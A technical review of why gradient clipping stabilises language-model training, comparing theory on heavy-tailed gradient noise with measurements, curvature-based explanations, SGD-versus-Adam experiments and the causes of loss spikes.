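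They also calculate how much precision a fixed threshold costs. For one parameter with stochastic gradient μθ + ξ and symmetric noise, they show that the variance of the averaged parameter, multiplied by K, approaches

E[min(ξ², λ²)] / (μ² P(|ξ| < λ)²)

Clipping lowers the numerator by limiting the noise, but it also lowers the denominator by weakening the average gradient's pull towards the minimum. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, clipping raises the variance by about 1% at λ = 2σ and 11% at λ = σ, and the increase approaches 57% as λ goes to zero. For some symmetric heavy-tailed distributions, a suitable threshold lowers the variance.

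Suvorikova and colleagues also tested clipping on real click data from an online shop's recommendations. They trained a 36-parameter model to predict what clicks would be if the shop displayed 80 items uniformly at random. The training data were 12.4 million displays chosen by a different selection rule, so they weighted each display by its probability under random selection divided by its probability under the actual rule. The largest weight was 12,500, which made some gradients very large. They chose a clipping threshold of 5 using separate training runs and measured the error on 1.4 million displays that the shop had selected at random.

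The error here is the 95th percentile, across runs, of the loss above its minimum. At the run length used to choose the threshold, clipping reduced this error to 0.63 times that of unclipped SGD. The ratio rose to 0.79 after 4.2 million steps and 1.89 after 33.6 million, because random error shrank as the run got longer while the bias from the fixed threshold remained. A threshold tuned on short runs can therefore be worse than no clipping in a long one, although this experiment used only plain SGD on a small quadratic problem.

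### Methods that do not clip gradients

Like clipping, normalised SGD with momentum limits the effect of an extreme gradient. It averages recent gradients and takes a step of fixed length in the direction of that average. Hübler, Pethick and Sra (2026) prove in *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* that a family of such methods achieves the same K^(−(α−1)/(3α−2)) rate as clipped SGD in the non-convex case.

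The method must average gradients before scaling them to length 1. In the earlier example with a true gradient of 0.5 and noise of ±10, scaling first would erase the true gradient. In the proof by Hübler and colleagues, momentum reduces the noise to about σ(1 − β)^((α−1)/α) but adds a lag of about ηL/(1 − β), because older gradients were computed at earlier parameters. With β = 0.9 and α = 1.5, a little under half of the noise remains. Balancing noise against lag requires β to approach 1 as runs get longer. At α = 2 and K = 100,000, β would be about 0.997, ignoring constants. The method has no clipping threshold, but its momentum setting depends on the length of the run much as a clipping threshold does.

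Muon belongs to this family. It replaces the averaged gradient of a weight matrix with a matrix whose singular values (its stretching factors in different directions) all equal 1. Hübler and colleagues measure progress by the sum of the gradient's singular values. For a matrix whose smaller side is 10,000, their bound on the number of samples contains a factor of 10⁴, compared with 10¹⁰ in the bound from earlier theory for ordinary normalised SGD at α = 1.5. They also prove that no method using only gradients can have a smaller factor in the worst case. Their analysis assumes that the singular values of the replacement matrix are exactly 1, which Muon only approximates in practice.

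Sign methods move every parameter up or down by the same amount, according to the sign of its averaged gradient. Yu and colleagues prove the K^(−(α−1)/(3α−2)) rate for SignSGD, Muon and Lion (a sign method with two momentum settings). Their theorems allow the noise to grow with the gradient, but then require a large batch. If the noise in each parameter's gradient can be as large as the gradient itself, the SignSGD theorem requires 8,192 independent gradients per step at α = 2 and about 741,000 at α = 1.5. These batch sizes come from a worst-case proof and are not recommendations.

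The theory is weaker for Adam. *The Convergence Behavior of Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Pang, 2026) analyses a version that divides the whole gradient by one running average of its squared length, instead of treating each parameter separately. This version converges when α is above 4/3, but even at α = 2, halving the target error multiplies the upper bound on the number of steps by about 90. Capping the length of each update lowers that factor to about 11, which is the best possible in this setting. At α = 1.5, the factor is about 93,000 without the cap and 23 with it. Because these are upper bounds, Adam itself may do much better. According to Yu and colleagues, however, Chezhegov and colleagues (2025) proved that unclipped Adam can converge poorly in single runs and that clipping fixes this.

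*On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling* (Oowada and Iiduka, 2026) studies standard Adam, with a separate scale for each parameter. Its theorem allows infinite-variance noise only if the loss is less smooth than most theory assumes. Under ordinary smoothness, it requires finite variance (α = 2). The theorem also uses momentum settings that change during training, with β₁ falling to 0 and β₂ rising to 1.

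### Assumptions that large-model training breaks

The strongest single-run guarantees are for convex losses, but neural-network losses aren't convex. The non-convex theorems guarantee only a small gradient, which can occur where the loss is high.

The theorems also require a threshold and learning rate that depend on σ, R, L and K. Nobody knows the first three for a language model, and the usual threshold of 1.0 doesn't depend on K. Nekrasova and colleagues show that when the noise does not grow with the gradient, any positive multiple of K^(1/α) gives the right convergence rate, so σ is no longer needed to set the threshold, though it is still needed to set the learning rate.

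Language-model training also clips the gradient before passing it to AdamW or Muon, whereas the theorems mostly cover clipped SGD, or AdamW and Muon without clipping. In the bilingual models where nearly every gradient exceeded the threshold, clipping gave almost all gradients the same length before the optimiser averaged them, but the theorem for normalised SGD requires averaging first.

Infinite variance is an idealisation. Oowada and Iiduka point out that when a program samples from a fixed, finite dataset, the gradients at any parameter setting take only finitely many values, so their variance is finite. The variance can still grow with the size of the dataset. If the moment of order α is at most σ^α, the variance for single examples can be as large as N^(2/α−1) · σ², where N is now the number of examples in the dataset. For a billion examples and α = 1.5, that is 1,000σ². Zhang and colleagues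 similarly note that their analysis remains relevant when the variance is finite but too large to be useful.

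## Are gradients in language-model training heavy-tailed?

Measurements on language models far smaller than current ones have repeatedly shown more extreme gradient noise than a Gaussian would produce. They do not establish whether the noise has a tail index below 2, where the theoretical case for clipping is strongest.

For text, the gradient's variance is always finite, even without the fixed dataset that Oowada and Iiduka considered. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 2,048 tokens can receive only finitely many inputs, so its gradient norm is bounded at any given parameter setting. In practice, it matters whether the noise follows a power law with α below 2 up to the largest sizes that a training run is likely to produce.

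### The first measurements

Şimşekli and colleagues (2019) proposed that gradient noise in neural networks follows an α-stable law, a distribution that keeps its shape when independent copies are added. The Gaussian is the α-stable law with α = 2, and those with α below 2 have power-law tails with tail index α. Şimşekli and colleagues fitted these laws to the noise in individual gradient coordinates of small image classifiers and estimated α below 2. Panigrahi and colleagues (2019), however, observed noise that looked Gaussian at batch sizes of 256 and above, at least early in training.

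Part of the disagreement comes from measuring coordinates instead of whole vectors. Zhang and colleagues found that the noise in an example from Şimşekli and colleagues was well concentrated when measured as a vector. Suppose a model has a million parameters with independent Gaussian noise, and the noise is 20 times larger in 1% of them. If we pool all the coordinates, about one value in 140 exceeds ten times the typical size, which looks like a very heavy tail. Yet the length of the whole noise vector varies by less than 1% from batch to batch. Norm clipping and most convergence theorems depend on that length.

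Zhang and colleagues then compared BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words, with ResNet-50, an image classifier. They held each model at its initial parameters and measured the length of the gradient noise in every batch of the dataset. The lengths for ResNet-50 resembled those of Gaussian noise, while BERT's had a long tail like that of an α-stable law. When they estimated the variance from larger and larger samples, the estimate for ResNet-50 on the ImageNet dataset settled, but BERT's was still changing at nearly 10 million samples.

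If gradients have a tail index α below 2, their sample variance tends to keep growing as the sample grows. At α = 1.5, it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in sample size, mostly in sudden jumps. The sample variance can also grow this way when the true variance is finite. For example, if one gradient in five million is 10,000 times longer than usual, these rare gradients account for about 95% of the variance. A sample of ten million contains only about two of them, so its variance estimate is still unstable.

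Zhang and colleagues also plotted the noise at the start of later epochs (passes through the data). BERT's noise became increasingly concentrated as training went on, whereas ResNet-50's hardly changed. The evidence for very heavy tails in BERT is therefore strongest at initialisation and may not apply to most of the run.

### Problems with estimating the tail index

Şimşekli and colleagues used an estimator that later studies of language models adopted. It splits the noise values into blocks of m, adds up each block and computes

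1/α̂ = (average of log|block sum| − average of log|single value|) / log m

The sum of m independent values from an α-stable law is typically m^(1/α) times as large as a single value. With m = 100, the sum is 10 times as large for a Gaussian (α = 2) and about 22 times as large for α = 1.5. The formula therefore recovers α when the data are α-stable.

The formula still returns a number for any other distribution, but that number need not be the tail index. For the Laplace distribution, which has exponentially falling tails and finite moments of every order, it gives an α̂ of about 1.6 with blocks of 10 and 1.8 with blocks of 100. The estimate approaches 2 only as the blocks become very long. An estimate below 2 shows that the noise is not Gaussian, but not that its variance is infinite or even unusually large.

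Other estimators use only the most extreme values. The best known, the Hill estimator, uses the k largest and has a relative error of about 1/√k, so an error of 5% requires 400 values from the tail. If the power law begins at the most extreme 1% of gradients, getting those 400 values requires computing 40,000 gradients at the same parameter setting.

The gradient norms that training programs already log are not a reliable test for heavy-tailed noise, because they combine the noise with the true gradient and each one comes from a different parameter setting. If the noise is Gaussian at every step but 20 times larger in 1% of steps, the pooled norms look heavy-tailed for the same reason as the pooled coordinates above.

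Measuring gradient noise requires the true gradient. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a fine-tuning dataset small enough to compute the gradient over every example. The model is fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to an existing model. The experiment holds the parameters fixed at selected checkpoints and compares each batch gradient with the full gradient. Computing the full gradient isn't feasible in pretraining, so researchers use the gradient of a larger batch instead.

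### Noise in small language models

Yu and colleagues trained nanoGPT, a small open implementation of GPT-2 with about 124 million parameters, on web text from the C4 dataset, using batches of about 262,000 tokens. At initialisation, the noise in individual gradient coordinates had more extreme values than Gaussian noise would.

They also found that the noise grew roughly in proportion to the gradient, both at initialisation and after 4,000 of the 10,000 steps. Their noise estimates combine gradients from successive steps, so some of the measured spread may come from changes in the true gradient. If the proportionality is real, a run could produce occasional extreme gradients when the true gradient is large, even if the noise at each fixed parameter setting had thin tails.

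In *Can Entry-Wise Clipping Give Spectral Control of Stochastic Gradients?*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied where gradient noise is located within a weight matrix, using 64 noise samples from one attention matrix of GPT-2. The samples with the largest single entries tended to have the largest top singular value, with a rank correlation of 0.79. For simulated noise spread over a few random directions, the correlation was −0.11. A simulation with 95% Gaussian entries and 5% from a distribution with infinite variance reproduced the observed pattern much better. However, 64 samples contain very little information about events rarer than one in 64, so a milder tail might fit equally well.

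Jiang, Semenov and Stich (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping*, estimated gradient noise in a 124-million-parameter model by subtracting a large-batch gradient from ordinary batch gradients. Most of the noise was in a few singular directions. Its largest singular values were often greater than the norm of the large-batch gradient, and its main directions were nearly perpendicular to that gradient's main directions.

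These descriptions are compatible, because a matrix with one huge entry also has one huge singular value. But Jiang and colleagues call the gradient's spectrum heavy-tailed because a few singular values within a single gradient are far larger than the rest, which is different from a heavy tail across batches. In their mathematical model, the noise spikes have a fixed size, so the variance is finite.

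### Variance that grows during training

"Unbounded variance" can also mean something other than infinite variance. Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, use it for noise whose variance is finite at every parameter setting but grows without limit as the parameters move away from their initial values θ₀. They fitted

variance = B² ‖θ − θ₀‖^a + G²

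to OLMo2 models of three sizes, where B, G and a are constants. The exponent a was 0.98 for 100 million parameters, 1.38 for 600 million and 1.49 for one billion. In the largest model, the fitted variance was about 95 at initialisation and doubled at a distance of about 530.

Fazla and colleagues moved the parameters in random directions instead of training them, so their measurements do not show how the noise changes along a real training path and do not conflict with the finding that BERT's noise became more concentrated. They used batches of only four 2,048-token sequences and approximated the true gradient with the gradient from a batch of 512 sequences. This approximation becomes less accurate as the tails get heavier. Its error would be about 9% of the noise being measured if the variance is effectively finite, and about 20% at α = 1.5.

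Growing variance can slow convergence as much as heavy tails. Fazla and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, halving the target gradient norm multiplies the number of gradients needed by 2^(4+a). For a = 1.49 that is about 45, compared with 16 for bounded variance and 32 for infinite variance with α = 1.5. They propose enlarging the batch as the parameters move away from initialisation. In pretraining runs with up to one billion parameters, this gave a lower validation loss than fixed small or large batches for the same number of tokens. It also took less than a tenth as many steps as training with small batches. These results support adaptive batch sizes but are not evidence for a tail index below 2.

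### Rare tokens as a source of extreme gradients

Language itself is one likely source of the extreme values. By Zipf's law, the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, so text contains a great many rare words. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, show how these frequencies enter the gradient. They study a linear model that predicts one of c tokens and has a separate row of weights w_k for each token k. When all weights start at zero, the gradient for that row is, up to its sign,

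π_k x̄ᵏ − x̄/c

Here π_k is the share of the data in which k is the correct token, x̄ᵏ is the average input in those cases, and x̄ is the average over all inputs. A stochastic gradient replaces π_k with the token's share of the current batch.

A rare token's share of a batch varies widely from batch to batch. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens follows Zipf's law exactly, the rarest makes up about one in 570,000 tokens of text. A batch of 8,192 tokens has about a 1.4% chance of containing it. When it appears, its share of the batch is about 70 times its long-run share, so a few rows of the weight matrix receive a sudden large gradient. In a batch of a million tokens, it appears 1.75 times on average, and its share fluctuates much less.

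Rare tokens alone cannot produce infinite gradient variance in the output layer. For one prediction, the gradient there has length ‖p − e‖ · ‖x‖, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities, e has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and x is the input to the layer. The first factor is never more than √2, and language models normally rescale x to a roughly fixed length. A tail index below 2 would need further amplification, for example in earlier layers. Song and colleagues attribute heavy-tailed noise to rare expressions and the composition of many layers. Kunstner and colleagues studied the performance gap between Adam and SGD and did not measure noise tails.

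### The effect of averaging over a batch

Averaging makes noise smaller, but whether it also makes it more Gaussian depends on α. If single draws exceed u with probability u^(−α), an average of N draws usually becomes extreme because of one enormous draw. That draw must be about N times as large as the resulting average. For large u, the probability that the average exceeds u is therefore about

N · (Nu)^(−α) = N^(1−α) u^(−α)

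The exponent on u is still α. As more terms are averaged, the power law begins farther out relative to the typical size of the average if the variance is finite, but not if α is below 2.

A batch of a million tokens contains fewer than a million independent draws, because tokens in the same sequence share a topic and a style, and a rare name often occurs several times in one document. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, the number is closer to 512. The table gives the approximate chance that noise exceeds ten times its typical size, using symmetric Pareto noise for the first two rows.

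| Noise in one draw | One draw | Average of 512 | Average of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | 1 in 63 | 1 in 70 | 1 in 70 |
| α = 3 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| Gaussian | 1 in 65 billion | 1 in 65 billion | 1 in 65 billion |

Real noise has a maximum size, so averaging over a large enough batch would make it nearly Gaussian, but the batch can need to be very large. If the noise follows a power law with α = 1.5 up to 1,000 times its typical size, the average begins to look Gaussian only when it contains many more than 1,000^1.5, or about 32,000, independent draws. An average of 512 draws would still behave much as if the variance were infinite.

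Evidence on real batches is mixed. Song and colleagues state that heavy-tailed noise remains after batch averaging. Jiang and colleagues find that filtering noise spikes out of the raw gradient typically helps with small batches, which suggests that averaging over larger batches removes much of this noise.

### Current models

These studies measured gradient noise in models with up to one billion parameters, and the measurements on the largest model used untrained weights and batches of about 8,000 tokens. Yu and colleagues measured noise partway through training, but in a model with about 124 million parameters. Current frontier models can have a trillion parameters and train on batches of millions of tokens. None of these studies measured the tail of the noise at that scale, so they don't establish that the noise there has a tail index below 2 or that it is effectively Gaussian.

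The language-model measurements above also leave out reinforcement learning. They all come from training on text, where no reward multiplies the gradient. Garg and colleagues (2021) reported heavy-tailed gradients in PPO, but on simulated control tasks.

A more direct test would be to freeze a partly trained model, compute gradients on batches of several sizes, and compare the median norm of the gradient noise. Doubling the batch size divides this norm by about 1.41 if the variance is effectively finite, and by about 1.26 if α is 1.5. The test does not assume an α-stable law, and it covers the batch sizes that matter in practice. Computing ten thousand gradients on batches of a million tokens each would require 10 billion tokens, or 0.1% of a training run on 10 trillion tokens.

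## Does heavy-tailed noise explain why clipping stabilises training?

Heavy-tailed noise explains only part of the benefit of clipping. In small transformers, SGD trains much worse than Adam even when every gradient is exact. In larger ones, SGD needs clipping most at large batch sizes, where gradients are least noisy. Clipping may also help by shortening steps where the loss curves sharply, or by reducing the gradients of parameters whose gradients are far larger than the rest.

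"Stabilises" can also mean either that clipping protects a run from a rare bad batch or that it allows a higher learning rate throughout the run. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the other.

The three explanations make different predictions:

| Reason clipping helps | If the noise is zero | Suitable threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed noise | Clipping has no benefit | Rises with the length of the run |
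| Curvature that grows with the gradient | Clipping still helps | Constant |
| Gradients of very uneven size across parameters | Limiting the largest parts still helps | Separate limits for separate parts |

### Curvature that grows with the gradient

The curvature explanation comes from Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*. They introduced the (L₀, L₁)-smoothness condition, which in full is

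‖∇²f(θ)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇f(θ)‖

Here ∇²f is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and its norm is the largest curvature in any direction.

Curvature limits the learning rate. On a one-parameter quadratic loss with curvature h, each gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by |1 − ηh|. The distance grows if η is above 2/h, so a learning rate of 1/h is safe.

If the gradient norm is G, the curvature can be as large as L₀ + L₁G. Without clipping, a fixed learning rate must be safe even where the gradient is largest. If that largest norm is M, η can be at most about 1/(L₀ + L₁M). Clipping at λ reduces the effective learning rate to ηλ/G wherever G exceeds λ, so steps are safe if

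ηλ/G ≤ 1/(L₀ + L₁G)

This condition is hardest to meet at G = λ, where it becomes η ≤ 1/(L₀ + L₁λ). The limit on η no longer depends on the largest gradient M, and the argument doesn't involve noise. With L₀ = L₁ = 1 and M = 1,000, the limit is about 0.001 without clipping and 0.5 with clipping at λ = 1. Koloskova and colleagues prove a similar result for every threshold, with a limit one-ninth as large.

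The gradient could still grow during the step. Zhang, He and colleagues show that its norm cannot exceed 4(L₀/L₁ + G) within a distance of 1/L₁. Clipping keeps steps shorter than this distance, so the curvature stays bounded throughout the step.

They also compare the number of steps needed to reach a small gradient norm ε. If Δ is the initial gap between the loss and its lowest possible value, clipped gradient descent needs at most about 20L₀Δ/ε² steps. For any fixed learning rate, there is a loss with the same constants on which unclipped descent needs at least about

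L₁MΔ / (8(log M + 1)ε²)

With L₀ = L₁ = 1 and M = 1,000,000, that is about 420 times as many. Their theorem for noisy gradients assumes that the noise never exceeds a fixed size, so it does not cover heavy-tailed noise.

Zhang, He and colleagues based the condition on measurements of an LSTM language model trained on the Penn Treebank. With a learning rate of 30 and a clipping threshold of 0.25, curvature and gradient norm rose and fell together. With a learning rate of 2, the correlation was much weaker, whether or not they clipped. They suggest that clipping allowed training to cross steep regions that an unclipped run must avoid. The measured relationship therefore depends partly on how they trained the model.

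Evidence for transformers is less direct. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) checks the condition layer by layer in a 124-million-parameter model and estimates L₀ ≈ 0 and L₁ ≈ 1.3 for the embedding layer. The condition fits better when measured with norms adapted to each layer than with the Euclidean norm used in norm clipping.

*Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025) proposes instead that curvature grows with the loss and tests this on language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. If so, curvature is highest early in training, when the usual warmup already keeps the learning rate low.

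### Training without noise

Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues suggested that heavy-tailed noise is why SGD trails Adam by more in language models than in image models. *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (Kunstner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by removing the noise.

They trained small transformers on two text datasets and fine-tuned another for question answering. They increased the batch size roughly fourfold at a time until a batch held almost the entire training set, and tuned the learning rate separately for each size. Full-batch training uses the exact gradient over the training data at every step, so it has no noise from sampling batches.

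As batch size increased, the gap between SGD and Adam stayed as large or grew. Beyond a certain batch size, SGD's progress per step barely improved, while Adam's continued to improve. If heavy-tailed noise were the main problem, SGD should have caught up as larger batches reduced the noise.

Kunstner, Chen and colleagues then tried two simpler methods. Normalised gradient descent, which is equivalent to norm clipping with a very low threshold and a correspondingly higher learning rate, outperformed plain gradient descent, but its gains from larger batches levelled off. With small batches, sign descent could do worse than SGD, but in full-batch training with momentum it closed most of the gap with Adam and sometimes outperformed Adam.

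The success of normalised descent suggests that limiting step length helps even without noise, as the curvature explanation predicts. But sign descent did better, so much of Adam's advantage seems to come from adjusting parameters separately.

The experiment used small models and a constant learning rate, and its full-batch runs were so short that they may represent only the beginning of normal training. It also compared SGD with Adam, not SGD with and without clipping. The results are strong evidence against noise as the main cause of the gap between Adam and SGD, but clipping could still protect small-batch training from extreme gradients.

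### Batch size and the need for clipping

*Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) found that clipping helped more at large batch sizes than at small ones. If clipping helped by limiting heavy-tailed noise, it should be most useful at small batch sizes, because averaging over fewer examples leaves more noise.

In experiments with a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on 1.3 billion tokens, SGD with well-tuned momentum and learning rate performed about as well as Adam with batches of 64 sequences of 512 tokens each, but fell behind with batches of 256 or 1,024. In a longer run with a one-billion-parameter model and batches of 16 sequences, SGD outperformed Adam.

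SGD did equally well with and without clipping at small batch sizes. At large batch sizes, training diverged without clipping, and clipping at norm 1.0 took effect more often. The large-batch runs also used higher learning rates because they covered the same data in a sixteenth as many steps. Clipping may therefore have been necessary because each update was larger, even though the gradients were less noisy.

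Curvature also appears to matter more at large batch sizes. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied pretraining runs of models with up to 787 million parameters. At saved checkpoints, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, corrected for directions that curve downwards, and simulated further training. In one run, the simulation was stable at the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate. This sensitivity disappeared when the learning rate or the batch size was small enough.

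Cai and colleagues show that curvature is large enough to matter at ordinary learning rates. They define the edge of stability by a learning-rate increase that makes the quadratic model diverge while real training hardly changes, so their results don't show that real training would diverge at the same point.

SGD with norm clipping still performs worse than Adam at large batch sizes. To find out why, Srećković and colleagues combined the direction of one optimiser's update with the length of the other's. Each combination performed about as well as the optimiser that supplied the direction. The gap therefore came mainly from the direction of the update, and norm clipping does not change the direction of a batch gradient. Limiting the largest 10% of momentum entries, which does change the update's direction, narrowed the gap.

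They also use sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, to explain why Adam gains more from large batches than SGD does. Suppose each example's gradient has Gaussian noise, and a parameter's true gradient is 1% of that noise's standard deviation. A batch of 64 gives the correct sign about 53% of the time, and a batch of 1,024 about 63%. Sign descent's average step in the right direction is therefore about four times as large with the larger batch. SGD's average step stays the same, because averaging more examples does not change the expected gradient.

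### SGD with a learning rate of 300

*Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest evidence that clipping can allow a higher learning rate. It first compares the factor by which each optimiser multiplies its averaged gradient. This factor is the learning rate η for SGD and η/(√v + ε) for Adam, so Adam's factor is large when gradients are small. In a 130-million-parameter model with the LLaMA architecture, Adam's factor averaged between about 100 and 10,000 for most of training, while SGD diverged if η was much above 0.5.

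During training, the norm of a layer's weights was 1,000 to 100,000 times the norm of its gradient. At a ratio of 10,000, a learning rate of 0.5 changes the weights by only about 0.005% per step. The ratio increased with batch size, which helps explain why SGD performs worst with large batches.

Two irregularities prevented SGD from using a higher learning rate. Individual layers had sudden gradient spikes, especially early in training. In the output layer, the rows of weights for common tokens had much larger gradients than the rest. Glentis and colleagues therefore added two clipping rules to SGD with momentum:

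- **Layer clipping** limits the root-mean-square size of each layer's update, ηm, to τ.
- **Token clipping** limits the norm of each token's row of momentum in the output layer to δ, before layer clipping.

The one-billion-parameter model was trained with τ = 0.0002 and δ = 0.001 on 20 billion tokens from the C4 web dataset, in batches of about one million. The table gives the final validation loss for each model size, with the learning rate in brackets.

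| Parameters | Plain SGD | SGD with both rules | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 5.07 (0.5) | 3.24 (100) | 3.11 (0.003) |
| 350 million | 4.14 (0.5) | 2.87 (200) | 2.78 (0.002) |
| 1 billion | 3.95 (0.5) | 2.60 (300) | 2.51 (0.002) |

In the largest model, the two rules closed about 94% of the gap between plain SGD and Adam, and the weights ended about 20 times farther from their initial values than with plain SGD. With both rules, the 130-million-parameter model's loss stayed between 3.24 and 3.26 across four random seeds.

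Both rules were necessary. With only one of them, the 130-million-parameter model had loss spikes and diverged at learning rates above 1. But the rules left the vast majority of gradients unchanged. Most of the improvement therefore came from the higher learning rate, which the rules made possible by controlling the few gradients they did change.

The experiment only partly supports the noise explanation. The layer spikes were occasional and extreme, but either an unusual batch or a steep region of the loss could have caused them. The output-layer imbalance was persistent and affected common tokens, so it did not come from rare bad batches. It fits better with the explanation based on uneven gradient sizes.

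These rules also differ from the norm clipping normally used in pretraining because they act on separate parts of the model and after momentum. Layer clipping also acts after multiplication by the learning rate, so at η = 300 it begins when the root-mean-square momentum exceeds about 7 × 10⁻⁷. The results do not show that clipping the global gradient norm at 1.0 would allow such a high learning rate, or that Adam would benefit in the same way, since it already makes the updates for different tokens much more even.

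### Bad batches and higher learning rates

A higher stable learning rate does not always make training faster. *To Clip or not to Clip* (Marshall, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) shows this for linear regression with many parameters and one example per step. In its analysis, clipping keeps a fraction μ of the average gradient and a fraction ν of the mean squared gradient, which multiplies the largest stable learning rate by μ/ν. It follows from the paper's equations that, with the best learning rate both with and without clipping, clipping multiplies the progress per step by μ²/ν.

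If the prediction errors are Gaussian and the threshold equals one standard deviation, after adjusting for the length of the input, then μ is 0.68 and ν is 0.52. Clipping then raises the largest stable learning rate by 32% but lowers the best possible progress per step by 10%. Marshall and colleagues prove that clipping cannot improve SGD's performance in this model when the noise is Gaussian. With Cauchy noise, which has infinite variance, clipped SGD can converge but unclipped SGD does not. Heavy-tailed noise therefore explains the benefit of clipping in this model if the tails are heavy enough.

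A badly chosen threshold can make training less stable. Suppose the noise is zero for 90% of examples and equally likely to be +A or −A for the rest. Near the optimum, a threshold just below A clips that 10% but hardly shortens their gradients. Clipping removes their average contribution to descent, so μ is about 0.9, while ν stays close to 1. The largest stable learning rate therefore falls by about 10%.

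In neural networks, protecting training from bad batches often allows a higher learning rate. Under SGD, a gradient 100 times longer than usual may do little harm at a learning rate of 0.5 but ruin the model at 300. Limiting such gradients makes the higher rate usable for all the other steps.

Experiments can still test the claims separately. Removing clipping at a fixed learning rate tests whether it protects the run, while retuning the learning rate with and without clipping tests whether it allows faster training. Glentis and colleagues provide the second kind of evidence for their rules. OPEN-1B looks more like a case of protection, because clipping acted only on rare, isolated steps. But gradient norms alone are not enough to tell whether those steps had unusual batches or crossed steep parts of the loss, or whether the run would have failed without clipping.

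### Thresholds in theory and practice

The noise explanation also conflicts with the fixed thresholds common in practice. Hübler, Fatkhullin and He (2024), in *From Gradient Clipping to Normalization for Heavy Tailed SGD*, point out that theorems for non-convex losses typically use a threshold that rises with the step number t:

λₜ = λ₁ · t^(1/(3α−2))

Over 100,000 steps, this threshold rises about 18-fold for α = 2 and 100-fold for α = 1.5, so clipping becomes rarer as training continues and its bias falls. *Why is Normalization Preferred?* (2026) notes the same conflict with practice.

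When Hübler, Fatkhullin and He trained language models with a constant clipping threshold, clipping became more frequent until it acted on every step, so clipped SGD turned into normalised SGD. Even after extensive tuning, clipped SGD did not outperform normalised SGD. The benefit of clipping in those runs therefore cannot have come from shrinking only a few rare outliers.

The curvature explanation fits a constant threshold better, but only when there is little noise. Gaash and colleagues (2025), cited by El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues, give a guarantee for convex losses with this kind of curvature. Even for light-tailed noise, it uses a threshold that grows like √K once noise dominates. Neither explanation justifies keeping the threshold at 1.0 for runs of every length.

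## What causes loss spikes, and which clipping rules stop them?

Noisy data, low numerical precision, optimiser settings and hardware faults can all contribute to loss spikes. In models with up to about 10 billion parameters, clipping rules that compare each gradient with recent ones have prevented more spikes than a fixed threshold. These rules can help only when the cause produces an unusually large gradient.

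*AdaGC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a spike whenever the training loss is at least ten standard deviations from its average over the previous 1,000 steps. Some spikes subside on their own, but others end in divergence, where the loss stays high and the run fails.

### Noisy data

Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, tested whether noisy data can make training diverge. They added random tokens to clean text and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, using 20 random seeds for each setting. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its earlier minimum for at least 600 steps. No run on clean text diverged.

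For a model with 540 million parameters, no run diverged when 30% of the tokens were noise, and every run diverged at 70%. Noise made from only five different tokens did more harm than noise from the whole vocabulary of 200,000, though it hardly mattered which five. Deeper models diverged more easily. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs with just 5% noise.

All these runs clipped the global gradient norm at 1.0, so ordinary clipping did not prevent the divergence. The instability appeared in attention, the part of a transformer that decides how much each token draws on earlier ones. Attention compares a query vector q with a key vector k by computing a score q·k/√d, called a logit, where d is the number of entries in each vector. If one logit is far above the rest, nearly all the weight goes to a single token and training becomes unstable.

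With noisy data, runs diverged only in settings where the largest logit exceeded about 1,800 at step 1,000. With clean data and too high a learning rate, the threshold was about 4,000, which the noisy runs never reached. An engineer could therefore use the logits to tell the two causes apart. The logits grew because the query and key vectors became longer. QK-layernorm, which rescales both vectors before their dot product is computed, eliminated every divergence, even at 70% noise.

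This study deliberately excluded brief spikes, counting a run that spiked and recovered as stable. In *SPAM*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied smaller disturbances in models with 60 million to one billion parameters. They found that a cleaner dataset led to fewer gradient spikes but did not eliminate them.

### Precision, optimiser settings and hardware

Wang and colleagues triggered loss spikes by raising β₂ in AdamW, by lowering ε, and by computing a normalisation layer in 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision. These runs also used global clipping.

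In another case, they interrupted a run and resumed it with the same data and random seed, and the spike did not return. They attribute this to FlashAttention, a fast implementation of attention whose gradients differ very slightly each time it runs. Some spikes therefore depend on numerical differences far smaller than the noise from sampling a batch.

Wang and colleagues also list silent GPU errors as a cause, but they rely on earlier reports and did not reproduce such an error. The mechanism is plausible because flipping one bit in the exponent of a stored number can multiply that number by 65,536. A single corrupted gradient entry could then dominate the norm of the whole gradient.

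### Rolling back a run

The usual remedy for a serious spike is to return to a saved checkpoint and skip the batches around the spike. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen et al., 2025) reports that the developers of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model did this for more than 20 spikes, skipping several hundred batches each time. When they replayed a batch that had preceded a spike, the spike did not reliably recur. They suspected that the spikes came from a rare combination of particular data and a particular optimiser state.

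A batch that is harmful at one point in training and harmless at another is not an outlier in itself, which complicates the heavy-tailed explanation. Most of the theorems in the earlier sections assume the same noise bound at every parameter setting and attribute large gradients to chance in sampling the batch.

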